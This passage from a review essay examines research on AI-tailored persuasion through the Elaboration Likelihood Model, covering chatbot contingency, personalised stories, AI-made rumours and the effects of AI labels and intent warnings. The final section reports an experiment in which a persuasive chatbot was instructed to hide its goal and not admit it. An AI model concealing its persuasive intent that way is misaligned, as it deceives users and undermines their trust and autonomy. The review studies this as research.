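| 0.13 | Outcome-relevant studies by other researchers | 1,856 | 7,424 |

A researcher who trusted the Ohio State results would recruit 100 people. One who trusted everybody else's would need more than 7,000.

For tailored messages, the effect on scrutiny may be smaller than 0.2. Changing the date of the exam shifted students' answers about whether it would affect them by 2.8 points on an 11-point scale, or 28 per cent of the range. Cultural tailoring shifted perceived relevance by 6 per cent of its range. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but a much smaller change in relevance should presumably have a smaller effect on scrutiny.

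Measuring attitudes before the message as well as after it would reduce the number of participants needed. When planning their experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) assumed that earlier attitudes would explain 45 per cent of the variation in later ones. On that assumption, a contrast of 0.2 requires about 431 people per group, or 1,725 in total. A study of that size is easily feasible, given that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covered nearly 77,000 people. But a question about tuition fees may start students thinking about them before they open the letter, which would limit how much difference relevance could make.

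Writing the weak messages may be harder than recruiting the sample. A language model asked to tailor a weak argument to a nursing student may strengthen it, for instance by adding a sentence on what higher fees would pay for. The gap between strong and weak letters would then shrink for reasons unrelated to how hard readers think. Researchers would have to keep the arguments constant, let the model change only the wording around them, and check with a separate group of readers that the weak version still produced mostly objections.

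### The sense of being answered

Unlike a web page, a chatbot responds to what the user has just typed. Communication researchers call the sense that a reply responds to one's own message "perceived message contingency." Kim and Wang (2025), in *Investigating the persuasive potential of communicating with generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, proposed that this sense makes people think more.

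One experiment on mental health compared ChatGPT with non-conversational online resources. ChatGPT gave people a stronger sense of being answered, which was associated with greater cognitive elaboration. Elaboration was in turn associated with greater self-efficacy, people's confidence that they could look after their own mental health. The link between feeling answered and elaboration was stronger among people who were more involved in the issue.

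This is the most favourable result for the Elaboration Likelihood Model in recent AI research. It supports Argyle and colleagues' unchecked assumption that interaction increases elaboration, and it gives personal involvement a role in the process. But involvement strengthened another factor's effect on thinking, which doesn't establish the model's basic claim that people with more at stake think more to begin with.

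The causal order is also uncertain, because Kim and Wang controlled who used ChatGPT but not who felt answered. Thinking hard may have made people feel answered, since someone who thinks hard about a problem will probably describe it in more detail and get a more specific reply. ChatGPT may also have given better or more suitable information than the web pages, which would be content matching.

How strongly the result supports elaboration in Petty and Cacioppo's sense depends on how elaboration is measured. People who have just discussed their own troubles with a chatbot may well report that they thought a great deal, but they could have been thinking about their troubles rather than the merits of any advice. A general question about mental effort would not separate the two. Researchers could distinguish them by coding participants' thoughts or by comparing responses to good and bad advice.

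Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Talking with AI about Mental Health*, had already reported a related result from a field experiment with 316 people. Some participants talked to ChatGPT about a stressful issue in addition to using online health resources, while others used only the resources. The chatbot increased the sense of being answered, especially among people who considered the issue more personally important. In the 2025 study, involvement instead strengthened a later step, the effect of feeling answered on thinking. Both findings are plausible, but a theory in which involvement can act at either step is easier to confirm than one in which the step is specified beforehand.

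A chat window may not be enough to make people feel answered. *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction* (Sundar, Bellur and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on website interactivity in which a chat function did not appreciably increase perceived contingency or engagement. The nursing student would have little reason to feel answered if the university's chatbot responded to her worry about extra shifts by repeating the brochure. Working out how many shifts a bursary would save her would give her a reason to feel answered, but it would also be a better argument, so an experiment would need to separate the two effects.

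### Stories that resemble the reader's own life

*When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) personalised stories around the reader's own difficulty with a healthy habit. The researchers asked 31 people aged 61 to 82 what they were trying to change, what got in the way and why it mattered to them. GPT-4o mini then wrote stories in which another older person faced a similar obstacle and made some progress with one small strategy. Each participant read two personalised stories and two fixed ones about eating habits, and rated every story on seven-point scales. One story in each pair was humorous.

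Participants rated personalised stories 0.58 points higher on relevance (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.90) and 0.40 points higher on how relatable they were. Ratings of empathy with the narrator did not change reliably, but more than half of them were already at the maximum of seven, which may have hidden a small effect. When participants had to choose one story, 26 of the 31 chose a personalised one as the most relevant, and 22 chose a personalised one when asked which narrator they empathised with most.

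Of the 29 people who discussed the stories afterwards, 20 described recognising their own behaviour, but only eight identified the personalisation. This is evidence for Claim 1, that tailoring raises perceived relevance, and it suggests that tailoring can do so even when readers don't know about it. The size of the effect is less certain because the sample was small, each rating came from a single question, and the personalised stories could differ from the fixed ones in topic, narrator and strategy as well as in how well they fitted the reader.

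Quan and colleagues did not measure how much people thought, but their interviews contain some good examples of elaboration. One participant, P28, compared two personalised stories about cycling and preferred the one in which the narrator put air in the tyres. In the other, the narrator only checked the pressure, which P28 called "too small of a step for me". P28 had judged the advice against a real situation. Of the 29 participants, 18 discussed whether the strategies were useful. But the researchers had asked them to compare the stories and explain their choices, so the interviews cannot show whether personalisation made anyone think this way while reading.

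P28's remark also illustrates how relevance can make a message less persuasive. People can more easily tell that a suggestion won't help when it concerns their own lives. A reader without a bicycle might not have questioned the advice about tyre pressure.

### Reading thought from public comments

For *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* (2025), Hou collected 11,942 existing comments from Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Bilibili in July 2024. The comments responded to AI-made rumours, including one that an ancient cliffside monastery had collapsed and another about a war between people and monkeys on Mount Emei. Two coders sorted each comment into the central or the peripheral route.

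They classified 90.5 per cent of the comments as peripheral and 9.5 per cent as central. Three quarters of the peripheral comments expressed emotion, and the rest were appeals to authority or the majority, personal attacks or simple agreement. Half of the central comments gave logic or evidence. One commenter, for example, pointed out that the monkeys in the video were an African species that doesn't live on Mount Emei.

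Many of the comments came from people who plainly didn't believe the rumours, so the figure of 90.5 per cent does not mean that nine in ten people believed them because of cues. The study's examples of emotional expression include calls for severe punishment of the people who made the fakes. Someone who writes "punish this type of garbage" has rejected the rumour, perhaps after inspecting it carefully, but the comment doesn't show how they reached that judgement.

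Two of the examples show how much the coding depends on what a commenter types. The coders classed a comment that AI fakes were terrifying as peripheral, but classed nearly the same comment as central when the writer added that they had visited the monastery that morning. The first writer may also have had good reasons for doubt and left them out. People rarely explain their reasoning under a short video, so a low rate of reasoned comments is weak evidence that few people reasoned.

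The coding scheme also departs from the model by counting questions about the source as central, including remarks about who profits from a rumour. Petty and Cacioppo would often regard a judgment based on the source's motives as peripheral, as when the student trusts the economist because the economist seems to argue against his own interests. Without these comments, the central share would fall to 6.7 per cent. The two coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement doesn't show that the scheme measures central processing correctly.

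Hou acknowledges that people who comment may be more emotional than those who don't, that the results may be specific to Chinese platforms, and that text gives only indirect evidence of thinking. The study also lacks comments on similar rumours made without AI, which it would need to test its main explanation, that realistic AI content reduces people's motivation and ability to think. If about 90 per cent of those comments also counted as peripheral, realism would not be the cause. The study didn't vary personal relevance either, so it can't show whether people who lived near the monastery examined the rumour more closely.

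### Reading time, recall and eye tracking

Researchers have hardly applied the other tests of elaboration to AI-written messages. No published experiment appears to have combined AI tailoring with strong and weak arguments, or used reading time or eye tracking to test whether people read a tailored message more closely.

The nearest case is *Sensed but Not Told*, in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their pupil size and heart rate while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo these readings and told it to adapt its tone to the person's apparent state. Before participants learned of this, they rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. The researchers used the readings for tailoring, but such readings could also help to measure thinking, because pupils widen with mental effort.

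The adapted conversations had slightly fewer turns, and the chatbot asked questions in 68 per cent of its replies, compared with 92 per cent in the unadapted conversations. If the persuasive benefit had come from making people think more, we might have expected more questions. The result fits better with a confident manner acting as a cue, although the sample was tiny and the researchers say that the logs don't explain the effect. They also describe the pupil readings as ambiguous. Pupils respond to light and emotion too, so a wider pupil would not by itself show that someone was weighing an argument.

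The other measures would have similar limits on their own. A student may spend a long time on the tuition letter because she is wondering how the university knew about her loan. Eye tracking could at least show whether she spent that time on the paragraph about placements or on the line with her name. Recall is the least promising measure, since in the exam experiment relevance changed how arguments affected students without changing how many they remembered. Reading time or eye movements could help explain a contrast near zero if the study also used strong and weak arguments. If tailoring made people look at the arguments longer but didn't widen the gap in persuasion between strong and weak ones, they were probably thinking about something else, or thinking with a bias.

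### AI labels as cues

A label saying that an AI wrote a message is information about the message's source. The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that such a label will have most influence as a cue when readers have little at stake. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans, who each read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

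The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Participants shown the AI label moved about 1 point less than those shown the human label and almost exactly as much as those shown no label, and neither difference was significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. About 95 per cent of those shown the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

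The design allows more than one explanation for this result. People may have been weighing the arguments and had no use for a cue. But both labels described the source as an expert, so neither source was clearly more trustworthy, unlike the two sources in the exam experiment. Gallegos and colleagues had also told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, so every reader saw signs of expertise in the text, with or without a label.

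The AI label may also have made some readers trust the message less while leading others to examine it more closely and find good evidence. With only one well-argued message for each policy, these two effects could cancel out and leave the average unchanged. A set of weak messages would have revealed any closer reading.

The researchers chose policies that few people discuss or hold firm views on, so most participants probably had little at stake. That should, if anything, have made them rely more on cues. The researchers also tested whether the labels' effects varied with party, education, age, experience with AI or prior knowledge of the topic, and found only that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. None of these factors measures personal relevance, and a student athlete who stood to earn a salary might have read the message quite differently from other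 participants.

### Warnings that a chatbot wants to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with a fuller warning, and asked people about their thinking. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot behaved the same way in all three conditions. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent AI label. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, a statement that its goal was to change their opinion, and a note that it had been told not to admit this.

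| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in support (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

The AI label again made almost no difference, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them hardly any new information. The statement of intent roughly halved the chatbot's effect.

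Participants then rated their agreement with three statements about counterarguing, such as "I argued against my conversation partner's points in my head." Those who had seen the statement of intent scored 0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had seen only the label, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice (3.4 against 3.0) and spent more time on the conversation, so they weren't trying to escape it.

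In this experiment, people appear to have engaged more and changed their minds less. The original Elaboration Likelihood Model allows for this result in two ways, although the popular version, in which engagement leads to persuasion, does not. The warning could have led people to scrutinise the arguments impartially and find them weaker than they first seemed. Or it could have biased their thinking, so that they looked for flaws and found them in good arguments as well as bad ones.

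All three questions about counterarguing concerned opposition to the message, so someone who examined a statistic and found it convincing had no statement to agree with. A rise in counterarguing could therefore mean that people thought more, or that they thought the same amount but less favourably. Thought listing would have captured both favourable and unfavourable thoughts.

Participants also answered these questions after reporting their final attitudes. Someone who has just reported little change may infer that she had been arguing back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that this order prevents them from establishing that counterarguing caused the fall in persuasion.

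Lower trust could also explain the fall, without any extra thought about the policy. People who saw the statement of intent found the chatbot more manipulative and rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They had learned that it had orders to hide its purpose, which is a good reason to discount what it said. The warning's effect was about the same whatever people had thought of the policy beforehand. This slightly favours a general loss of trust, because a warning that mainly made people defend their existing opinions would probably have had a larger effect among opponents.

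The finding matters for tailoring because an obviously personal message can make its purpose obvious too. A nursing student who notices that the tuition letter mentions her ward, her loan and her commute may start to wonder what the university wants from her. She would think more, partly about the letter's arguments, but she would start from suspicion. The same suspicion may explain why personal framing backfired for the neutral assistant in Yazan and colleagues' study.

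Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how important participants found their policy, which averaged about 43 out of 100, but they didn't vary how much the policy would affect them. An experiment that did would help to explain the warning's effect. In the tuition example, half the students would have to pay the higher fee and half would have graduated, and half of each group would be warned that the letter was meant to change their minds. If the warning is only a cue to distrust the university, it should affect the students who will have to pay less than the others, since they have a reason to judge the arguments for themselves. If it biases how students think about the arguments, the students who will have to pay should be affected more, because they will think about the arguments more.
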